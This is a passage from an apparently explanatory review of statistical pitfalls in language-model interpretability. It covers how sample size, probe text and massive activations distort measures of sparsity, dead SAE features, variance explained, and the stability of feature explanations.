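Someone who claims that a model has four stages could check the number in four ways, after fixing the boundary rule in advance:

1. **Resample documents.** Recompute the heatmap on many random halves of the documents, and report how often the count is four and how far the boundaries move. Drawing documents with replacement, as an ordinary bootstrap does, would cause a problem here. Repeated documents are compared with their own copies, which brings back the bias that debiased CKA removes.
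2. **Drop the largest activations.** Remove the 0.1%, 1% and 10% of tokens with the longest activation vectors in any layer, using the same tokens for all layers. If the stages disappear, they belong to those tokens.
3. **Use every layer.** In a model that drifts steadily, measuring layers 0, 4, 8, 20 and 24 creates a jump between 8 and 20 that looks like a boundary.
4. **Compare with smooth drift.** Simulate models without stages by starting from the first layer's real activations and adding a random update at each layer. The updates should have the same covariance as the real ones and produce the same overall change from first layer to last. If the rule finds four stages in many of these simulations, finding four in the real model means little.

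The smooth-drift simulation should let the pace of change vary gradually with depth. Real models often change fastest near the first and last layers, as the interventions suggest, and any such model would appear to have stages when compared with a simulation that drifts at a constant pace. Varying the pace makes the test stricter, so that only abrupt changes count as stages. Shuffling the inputs, as in Gröger and colleagues' calibration, can't replace this comparison. All layers add to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers will be more similar than shuffled ones whether or not the model has stages.

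Of the studies discussed here, the one by Nguyen and colleagues came closest to this test. They compared all layers and removed the dominant inputs, which covers two of the four checks. They also repeated the analysis on networks trained from different starting points. Their networks were image classifiers with small training sets, and they left large language models to later work.

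## Why does measured sparsity depend on how much text is used?

A layer is sparse if only a few of its neurons or SAE features are active at a time. Researchers measure this in at least five ways. As the probe set grows, some of these measures settle around a fixed value while others keep moving in one direction. Two teams can therefore report different sparsity for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

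### Five numbers under one name

| Quantity | How to compute it | Effect of more text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of active neurons | Neurons above a threshold at a token, divided by all neurons, averaged over tokens | Narrows the estimate |
| L0 | Non-zero features at a token, averaged over tokens | Narrows the estimate |
| Firing rate of one feature | Tokens where it fires, divided by all tokens | Narrows the estimate and makes lower rates measurable |
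| Share of features alive | Features that fire at least once, divided by all features | Can only raise it |
| Kurtosis of one neuron | Average fourth power of its deviation from its mean, divided by its squared variance | Usually raises it if the neuron fires rarely |

L0 and the share of active neurons are both averages over tokens. Apart from the threshold, they differ only in scale. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in language models, reports an L0 of 288.3 for one of its SAEs, which is 0.25% of the SAE's 114,688 features.

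The share of features counted as alive depends on each feature's highest value in the sample. New tokens can raise that value but never lower it, so a feature that has fired once stays alive no matter how much text follows.

The lowest non-zero firing rate *n* tokens can give is 1/*n*, so the left edge of a logarithmic plot of all features' rates depends on the sample size.

Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a neuron's activation is usually near zero but occasionally large. For a neuron that is 1 on one token in 100,000 and 0 otherwise, kurtosis is about 100,000. But the kurtosis of 1,000 values can't exceed about 1,000, and if the neuron never fires in the sample, the formula divides zero by zero. Some researchers instead compute kurtosis across all neurons at each token and then average over tokens, and this version behaves like L0.

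### When half the dictionary looks dead

Take an SAE with a dictionary of 10,000 features, half of which fire on one token in 100 and half on one in 100,000. All of them work, so the true share alive is 100%. By the earlier calculation for rare features, the expected share alive after *n* independent tokens is

1 − ½(1 − 1/100)ⁿ − ½(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

| Tokens | Rare features seen | Share alive | "Dead" features | Expected L0 |
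| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50.5% | 4,950 | 50.05 |
| 100,000 | 3,161 | 81.6% | 1,839 | 50.05 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 0 | 50.05 |

With 1,000 tokens, a researcher would conclude that training had wasted half the dictionary. L0 is the same in every row because it is the sum of the firing rates. The rare half contributes only 0.05, so L0 would barely change without those features.

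Burstiness slows this rise in real documents. If each rare feature again fires in bursts of five per document, 100,000 tokens reveal about 18% of the rare half instead of 63%, and the share of features alive is 59%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) provides some evidence for such clustering. It measured how strongly a model's activations keep pointing in a feature's direction after the feature fires. This signal faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences assembled from sentences of different documents. This evidence is indirect because the signal can persist without the feature firing again.

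### How long must a feature stay silent?

Researchers call a feature dead if it doesn't fire within some number of tokens, but they disagree about the number. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, uses 100,000 tokens and regards about 10% inactive features as satisfactory. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, apply the idea to a model's own neurons and use one training step, or about a million tokens. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, use 4 million, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses 10 million. For a feature that fires on one token in a million, the choice matters a great deal:

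| Silent for | Study | Chance that the feature counts as dead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 tokens | *Llama Scope* | 90% |
| 1.05 million | Cetin and colleagues | 35% |
| 4 million | Ye and colleagues | 1.8% |
| 10 million | *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | 0.005% |

Some of these windows are for monitoring training, where a false alarm may do little harm. They become a problem when someone compares the percentages across papers.

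Even with the same window, the comparison can be unfair to larger dictionaries. *Llama Scope* has SAEs with about 33,000 and 131,000 features, and both kinds activate 50 per token. On average, a feature therefore fires once every 655 tokens in the smaller dictionary and once every 2,621 in the larger. The wider SAEs' firing rates are lower overall, so more of their features will probably look dead on the same text.

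Ye and colleagues found that 98.8% of the features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B were alive on a sample of 4 million tokens, which leaves about 200 silent ones. Another sample of that size could give a different count, although they consider error bars inapplicable because the metric is a count. If a feature is silent for *n* independent tokens, we can say with 95% confidence only that its firing rate is below about 3/*n*. For 4 million tokens, that limit is about one in 1.3 million, so features counted as dead may just fire very rarely.

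Bootstrapping can't provide the missing error bar, because each resample contains only text from the original sample and so can never have more live features than the original.

Ecologists have a better tool, because their surveys can also miss species that exist. Anne Chao's 1984 estimator gives a lower bound of *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) on the number of unseen species, where *f*₁ species appeared exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice. In the example with 100,000 tokens, about 1,839 features fire once and 920 fire twice, so the estimate is 1,839 unseen features, which matches the true number. With 1,000 tokens, the estimate is only about 120, although 4,950 features are unseen, so the estimator also needs a reasonable sample. For features that fire in bursts, it is safer to count the documents they fire in than the tokens.

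The most direct check would be to plot the share of features alive against sample size for one fixed SAE. No one seems to have published such a plot. *Llama Scope* does include histograms of firing rates, which could be used to estimate the share alive in smaller samples but not in larger ones.

### Features that more text won't revive

Some features really are dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*) trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but more than 70% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

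They trace the difference to dimensions whose average value is large compared with their variation. A basic SAE feature fires when **w**·**x** plus a bias is positive, where **x** is the activation and **w** is the feature's weight vector. If **μ** is the average activation, **w**·**x** is the sum of a constant, **w**·**μ**, and a part that varies from token to token. When the constant is very negative, the varying part is never large enough to make the feature fire.

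Suppose the varying part is roughly normal and the bias is zero. If the constant part is six standard deviations below zero, the feature fires about once in a billion tokens and is effectively dead. If it is four standard deviations below, the feature fires about once in 32,000 tokens, so a sample of 100,000 tokens would usually include at least one firing.

Simon and colleagues measure how severe the problem is with γ = ‖**μ**‖/‖**σ**‖, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.89 with the share of features dead at the start of training, depending on how death is defined. These features can revive during training once the SAE's bias has learned the mean, but this is very slow when γ is high, and running more text through the finished SAE won't revive the ones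 that are still dead.

Cetin and colleagues also found that training can cause neurons to die. When they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a penalty on active neurons, over 30% of the neurons died. In another run, they nudged the weights of dead neurons back towards random starting values after every step, and almost none stayed dead. Both runs used a window of about a million tokens, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. L0, the average number of active neurons, was 29 out of 5,632 in both runs, so it depends little on how many neurons are dead.

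### Zeros that aren't quite zero

Counting active neurons is simple if the inactive ones are exactly zero. ReLU, an older activation function, guarantees this by turning every negative input into zero. Most current language models use smoother functions, such as GELU or SiLU. SiLU turns −3 into −0.14 and −10 into −0.0005. The common SwiGLU design then multiplies this output by a second number, and the result is also almost never exactly zero.

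Cetin and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one with ReLU and one with SiLU, without a sparsity penalty. On average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer (16%) were non-zero with ReLU, while all of them were non-zero with SiLU. Yet the two models performed about equally well on a set of reasoning tasks, with an accuracy of 46.4% for ReLU and 47.1% for SiLU.

A threshold other than zero makes it possible to measure sparsity for smooth activation functions, but the result then depends on the threshold. If a layer's values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 92% of them are further than 0.1 from zero and 32% are further than 1. If the values were ten times smaller, only 32% would be further than 0.1 from zero. Using more text makes these percentages more precise but doesn't remove their dependence on the threshold.

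In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of scale with a top-*p* rule. It keeps the largest values until their absolute sizes add up to a fraction *p* of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For the values 10, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, a *p* of 0.75 keeps two of the seven and a *p* of 0.9 keeps five. They choose the *p* that gives the highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99% of its performance.

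This "critical sparsity" depends on the task. For LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually removing noise, it ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 83% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore warn against calibrating a threshold on one dataset and using it on others. Some of the variation may be random, though. HumanEval, one of their programming tests, has only 164 problems, so the 1% tolerance allows a model to solve at most one fewer problem.

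The threshold also changes which neurons count as alive. When Ye and colleagues counted any positive value as active, 99.9% of Gemma-2-2B's own neurons were alive, compared with 98.4% when they counted only the ten strongest neurons at each token. A randomly initialized model scored 100% under the first rule, so a high share of live neurons isn't evidence that a model has learned anything.

### Other texts, longer texts

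L0 is largely a design choice, so comparing it between texts requires using the same SAE. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers SAEs for every layer of Qwen3-8B with an L0 of either 50 or 100. In *Llama Scope*, changing the SAE type reduced L0 from about 150 to 50 on the same layers, with equal or better reconstruction. Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real model, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, of which 34 are active on average.

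For a fixed SAE, the published differences between kinds of text are fairly small. *Llama Scope* trained its SAEs on documents of up to 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction error in the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. Very long documents differ from ordinary web text in more than length, so length may not fully explain these increases. On 4,000 chat histories run through the chat version of Llama, L0 rose significantly only at the last layer.

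An SAE that keeps exactly 50 features per token has an L0 of 50 on any text, so a mismatch between that number and the number a text needs would appear only in the reconstruction error. Lubana and colleagues show that the usual training objectives assume equally sparse activations at every position, although activations become more complex as a text goes on. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, the error of SAEs for attention layers rises with position but barely changes after 100 tokens. A constant L0 across texts is therefore informative only alongside the reconstruction error.

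A model's own neurons can show the opposite pattern. In the sparse models that Cetin and colleagues trained, far more neurons were active at the first few positions than later on. Suppose the first 10 positions averaged 300 active neurons and all later ones 30. Sequences of 32 tokens would then average 114 active neurons per position, and sequences of 2,048 tokens 31. A probe set of short prompts would make such a model look much less sparse than long texts would, however many prompts it contained.

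Measured sparsity also depends on which words the text contains. Fragments of web links such as "doi" and "gov" activated the fewest neurons, while words like "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. Text full of links therefore tends to look sparser than an encyclopedia.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* reports larger differences between languages. On the same task, L0 was 288 for English, 268 for Chinese and 219 for Arabic. But the study apparently trained a separate SAE for each language, on only about three tokens per feature, so the gap may come from the SAEs rather than from how the model handles the languages. Running translations of the same texts through one SAE would be a fairer test, though token counts would still differ between languages.

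None of these comparisons isolates the amount of text, and no one seems to have published a curve of L0 against the number of tokens. L0 is an average, so if it drifts as the probe set grows, the mix of texts or positions has most likely changed.

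## Why can a few tokens decide how much variance is explained?

L0 gives every token equal weight, but variance depends on squared distances from the average, so a token whose activation lies 100 times further away than usual counts as much as 10,000 ordinary tokens. Most language models produce a few such activations in nearly every text, and the percentage of variance explained can depend almost entirely on how many of them the probe set contains.

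### Total variance and the share explained

The total variance of a layer is the average squared distance between the tokens' activations **x** and their mean **x̄**. It equals the sum of the variances of the individual dimensions. If a method turns each activation into a reconstruction **x̂**, then

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / Σ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²

Statisticians call the fraction of variance explained R². It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for one that is worse. The reconstruction can come from an SAE, a few principal components or the word directions of the Jacobian lens.

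The participation ratio, the measure of dimensionality used earlier for CKA, is close to 1 if a single direction carries nearly all of this total.

### One token in a thousand

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions with a variance of 1 each, so the total variance is 1,000. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 in the first dimension, the total rises by 1/1,000 × 999/1,000 × 1,000² = 999, so these tokens contribute about half of all variance. The participation ratio falls from 1,000 to about 4.

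A sample of 200 independent tokens has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing no such token. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the outlier exactly and explains 60% of the remaining variance:

| Outliers among 200 tokens | Chance | Outliers' share of variance | Variance explained | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82% | 0% | 60% | about 167 |
| 1 | 16% | 83% | 93% | about 1.4 |
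| 2 | 1.6% | 91% | 96% | about 1.2 |
| True values | | 50% | 80% | about 4 |

No sample of this size comes close to the true values. Precision depends on the number of outliers, so 100,000 tokens are only about as informative here as 100 observations. With 100,000 tokens, the outliers' share would typically be within 2.5 points of 50%.

### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found an early version of the problem in GPT-2 and three other language models. They studied cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activations, on 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia. One to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity scores. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed over 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. However, the influence of these dimensions on the models' predictions was not proportionally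 large. Standardizing each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, largely fixed the scores.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks at single values instead of whole dimensions. It calls a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive values appeared in only two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Neither dimension was among the outlier dimensions that are large at many tokens. Almost any sample will reveal an outlier dimension of that kind, but a massive activation appears only if the sample includes a token where it occurs.

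Models depend on these values, even though the values barely change from text to text. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B lowered average accuracy on a set of tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their usual averages had almost no effect. A large share of a layer's variance can therefore come from nearly constant values.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token produces massive activations. The researchers put every vocabulary token in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and over 98% of the tokens produced massive activations in each model. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This moves its representation towards a direction that an early feed-forward layer greatly amplifies.

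The size of these values also depends on how developers build and train a model. In 7-billion-parameter models that the same researchers trained from scratch, an extra normalization step reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, and another variant reduced it to 92. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it to 12,275. All these models predicted text about equally well, so models with similar performance can have very different total variance. Other changes may not remove the outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave smaller models a separate, protected channel for their output, and the first-token outlier reappeared inside it.

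### Longer texts dilute the first token

If every text has one massive activation, at its first token, then these outliers make up a smaller share of the tokens in longer texts. With the values from the example above, they would account for 97% of the variance in texts of 32 tokens, 89% at 128 tokens, 66% at 512 and 20% at 4,096. Adding more texts of the same length wouldn't change these percentages.

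Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a related bound for activations without the mean subtracted. If *M* is the squared length of the first token's activation and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, a single direction carries at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the total squared length. Each additional token increases *R* but not *M*, so the bound falls. To test the cause, they removed the feed-forward output that makes the first activation massive in LLaMA3 8B, and the layer's activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

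Measurements by Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, fit this dilution closely. They computed the share of variance on the first principal component (PC1) for Wikipedia passages cut off at 128 or 512 tokens. With the longer cutoff, the share fell only from 96.66% to 95.56% in GPT-2 and from 96.59% to 95.45% in Llama-3.1-8B. But many passages were too short for the longer cutoff to matter, and the token counts imply that the average length rose by just 31% and 36%. If the ratio of PC1's variance to the rest is inversely proportional to length, the share should fall to 95.68% and 95.43%, very close to the measured values. By the same rule, GPT-2's share would be roughly 68% for texts of 1,024 tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond their data.

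Without the first position, PC1's share drops below 4% in both models. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%, so that model must have massive activations at other positions too. Leaving out the first position may explain why two papers disagree. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) states that every model examined so far has these outliers. But *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent words, reports maximum values of only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B and finds that it takes hundreds of components to explain most of the variance. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reports values around 8,000 and finds that one or two components are enough. The results for both models would make sense if the study's measurements left out the first token.

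### How 99.96% can hide a third of the variance

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on the middle layers of several models, with 64 active features per token, and separated the error along PC1 from the rest. If *w* is PC1's share of the variance, then

total unexplained = *w* × unexplained along PC1 + (1 − *w*) × unexplained elsewhere

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The usual figure then understates the error elsewhere by a factor of 1/(1 − *w*), which is about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The last column below gives the rise in the model's prediction error (cross-entropy, in nats per token) when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations:

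| Model | Variance on PC1 | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Rise in prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Qwen is 180 times better than the one for Gemma when judged by total variance, but it is worse outside PC1 and raises the model's prediction error more. Error outside PC1 doesn't reliably indicate how much prediction error will rise either, since Pythia-70M has the lowest error outside PC1 and the largest rise in prediction error.

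The models depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with the overall average, Qwen's prediction error rose from 2.58 to 8.44. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, however, replacing the value with the average for the token's position had almost no effect. PC1 accounts for about 97% of the variance in these two models, but they need little from it beyond the token's position, so an SAE deserves little credit for reconstructing it.

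To fix this, they subtracted PC1 before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. With the same number of active features, this reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. It also made the SAEs' most important features far more reproducible. In GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in an SAE trained from another random starting point rose from 5.5% to 73%.

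Massive activations can also make an SAE look far worse than it is. *Qwen-Scope* left out activations of extreme length when training its SAEs. Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs, for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, on ordinary text. It explained −2% of the variance on all tokens, but 76% after they removed the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations. In passages of up to 128 tokens, 0.8% is about one token per passage.

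*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) had the same problem with Qwen3-8B. At layers 6 to 15, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all the reconstruction error. In the other models it examined, leaving out such tokens changed the score by less than 0.03.

### Counting dimensions with too few samples

Even without outliers, a small sample's participation ratio is too low, which the formula for CKA's chance level already took into account. Data with equal variance in all of 4,096 dimensions should give 4,096, but 500 independent samples give only about 446. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general approximation that also covers unrecorded units:

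1/estimate ≈ 1/inputs + 1/recorded units + 1/true value

For a language model, the middle term disappears. The number of independent inputs needed to come within 5% of the true value is then about 19 times that value, which is 78,000 inputs for the example but only 950 if the true value is 50.

Their corrected estimator follows the same principle as debiased CKA. They tested it on Llama 3, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, although it still showed roughly how dimensionality rises and falls across the layers. The corrected estimate hardly depended on the number of sentences.

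The approximation assumes that all activations have similar lengths, so massive activations can break it and even reverse the direction of the error. In the earlier example, a sample without outliers gives 167 when the true value is 4, and no correction can account for a token that isn't in the sample. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes another upward bias, which occurs when each row of the matrix is an average over a limited number of contexts. The noise in these averages goes in all directions, so the data seem to have more dimensions than they do. The paper corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves, averaging each half separately, and computing the participation ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages, because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other.

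### Two formulas with the same name

Two teams can get different figures from the same SAE and activations because people use "variance explained" for different formulas, as Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in a forum post. One formula divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean, as above. The other computes this ratio for each token and averages the ratios. SAELens and SAEBench, software packages for training and testing SAEs, used the second formula when he wrote.

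The gap can be large when there are outliers. Take 99 ordinary tokens with a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.4, and one outlier with a squared distance of 1,000:

| Squared error on the outlier | Ratio of totals | Average of ratios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95.5% | 60.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 59.4% |

The average of ratios is much less sensitive to the outlier, but a token very close to the mean can distort it, because the denominator is tiny and even a small error can produce a huge ratio. Heimersheim prefers the ratio of totals because it matches the usual definition of R². He also mentions a third version, which computes the figure for each dimension and then averages the results.

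He discovered the discrepancy through his own mistake. He had replaced each activation of Pythia-70M with the centre of its nearest cluster and compared the result with SAEBench's figures for SAEs. The clusters seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active features could match. With consistent formulas, the clusters explained 72% to 87%, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, which by itself raised one figure from 72% to 80%.

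Within a layer, the two formulas gave roughly proportional results for the SAEs he compared. Either formula will therefore usually rank SAEs for the same layer correctly, as long as everyone uses the same one. The ratio differed between layers, so you can't simply convert a figure from one formula to the other.

### A higher R² and a worse prediction

High-variance directions aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for a model's output, so researchers also replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compared this test with R² on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Its 36 SAEs covered three depths in each model and six sparsity levels, from 8 to 256 active features. Each SAE was trained on 10 million tokens, and the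 evaluation used 200 sequences of 256 tokens.

At the middle layer with 8 active features, R² rose from 0.807 in the smaller model to 0.961 in the larger. The behavioural score, which is 1 if the prediction error doesn't change and 0 if it doubles, fell from 0.340 to 0.235, meaning the reconstructions raised the prediction error by 66% in the smaller model and 76.5% in the larger. R² was higher and the behavioural score lower in the larger model at all six sparsity levels for this layer.

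R² rose because the total variance grew more than the squared error did. The larger model's squared error per token was 3.7 times as high (161 against 44), but its total variance was 18 times as high (4,131 against 227). The participation ratio of its middle layer was about 1.2, so nearly all of that variance lay along one direction. Measures that don't divide by the total variance, such as the average relative error per token, showed a worse reconstruction in the larger model.

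The evidence for the drop in the behavioural score is much weaker. The 95% intervals, from a bootstrap over sequences, were 0.169 to 0.469 for the smaller model and 0.050 to 0.382 for the larger. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially if both models processed the same sequences, but a bootstrap of the difference itself would have been more informative. The results at the six sparsity levels aren't independent evidence, since they share the same models and test texts. Each SAE was also trained only once.

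A bigger problem is that 10 million tokens were too few to train the SAEs properly, and the larger model's SAEs may have been affected more. With 32 active features and 100 million training tokens, the larger model now scored higher than the smaller one, 0.920 against 0.898. With 8 features, where the original gap was widest, training on 50 million tokens raised the smaller model's score from 0.340 to 0.670. The log contains no matching run for the larger model, so it's unclear whether the gap at 8 features would remain after longer training.

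## Do feature explanations and circuits survive new texts?

The measurements so far describe whole layers. Researchers also use probe sets to work out what parts of a model do, such as which concept a feature responds to or which components carry out a task. The resulting descriptions and diagrams are estimates from a sample of texts too.

### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by running many texts through the model and looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this for BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with 624,712 sentences from four collections. The pattern for neuron 221 changed with the collection. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering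 dataset, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people pulling documents out of briefcases and business cards out of pockets.

To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether the sentences were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special. The average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

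Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, since even the smallest collection had 58,645 sentences. Another 100,000 Quora questions would probably turn up more questions about songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and that nearby sentences tend to have similar meanings. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, but the collection determines which sentences those are.

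They also checked whether words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the question-answering passages, but for only 7.4% in both, so most of these trends held in only one collection. If the trends in the two collections were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 6%.

Explanations of image models can also depend on the probe set. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained a scene-recognition network using two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. One standard method names each neuron after the concept that best matches its strongest activations. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names with the two sets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. With another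 method, the prediction "hockey arena" seemed to rest on grandstands, goals and ice rinks when using one set, and on playthings and roads when using the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the difference comes from what the photographs show. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal and 0.5% of ADE20k. They recommend probe sets that resemble the model's training data.

### Scoring explanations automatically

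An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret, so researchers have one language model read texts that activate a feature and write an explanation. A second language model scores the explanation by using it to predict where the feature fires. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much these scores depend on choices in the procedure.

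They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, with between 100 and 267 features in each experiment. They compared four scores:

- Simulation is the correlation between the activations that the scoring model predicts and the real ones.
- Detection measures how well the scoring model can tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.
- Fuzzing measures whether it can tell if the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
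- Purity is high if the feature's strongest activations fall on texts that express the concept in the explanation.

They then varied one choice at a time. They took texts from the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. Within the Pile, they made five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated a feature most. They also had two language models write explanations, and they reworded each explanation three times.

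For each choice, they computed the ICC, treating each feature's repeated scores as a group. A high value is good here because it means features keep their scores. An estimate can be slightly negative if a feature's repeated scores differ more than the scores of different features. They follow the convention that values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
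| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. With an ICC of 0.15, a feature that scores one standard deviation above the mean on one corpus will score only 0.15 standard deviations above the mean on another, on average. All eight values for a change of corpus are poor.

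The rankings were just as unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both sets together. Two top-ten lists that share four features contain 16 different features, so their index is 4/16, or 0.25. Two random lists of ten from 200 features would have an index of about 0.03. On both models, the top ten by simulation score on one corpus overlapped with the top ten on another no more than random lists would. But when only the wording changed, the top tens by detection score on Pythia-160M shared about nine features.

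A feature's explanation can change when the texts change. On the Pile, the language model described feature 3070 of the Pythia SAE as responding to descriptions of products, services or technical processes. On Wikipedia, the explanation was "Disclosures, revelations, or directives", and the simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. But a feature's different explanations can also be related. Feature 7223 seemed to respond to bacteria and infections on the Pile and to computer viruses on code, with a simulation score of about 0.8 or higher on both. It may well represent a broader idea of infection.

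### Is it the domain or the noise?

Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised feature can legitimately score differently on Wikipedia and on code. They doubt that specialisation explains all the differences, because the rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. The results for repeated draws support this doubt, since all of those texts came from the Pile. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation (algebraic equations and expressions), but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking whether the explanations agree therefore can't replace checking the scores.

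The scores rest on very few texts. Detection uses ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't, so one judgement changes the score by 0.05. If the scoring model is right 65% of the time, 20 judgements give a standard error of up to 0.11. Scores on the Pile had a standard deviation of only 0.09 across features, so chance could explain much of the spread. Chance may also explain much of the spread in simulation scores. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but the published prompt calls for one number per text. A weak correlation based on 10 to 20 texts has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3, and the scores within each draw had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.35.

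Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there may be few stable differences between features to detect.

They mainly conclude that procedural choices affect scores more than SAE design does. When they compared three designs, the design accounted for 15% of the variance in one case and at most 3% in the other seven. Corpus and draw together accounted for 37% to 88%. These percentages are for individual features' scores, but researchers usually compare designs by averaging over many features. With 250 features and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of only 0.02, provided that the noise in different features is independent.

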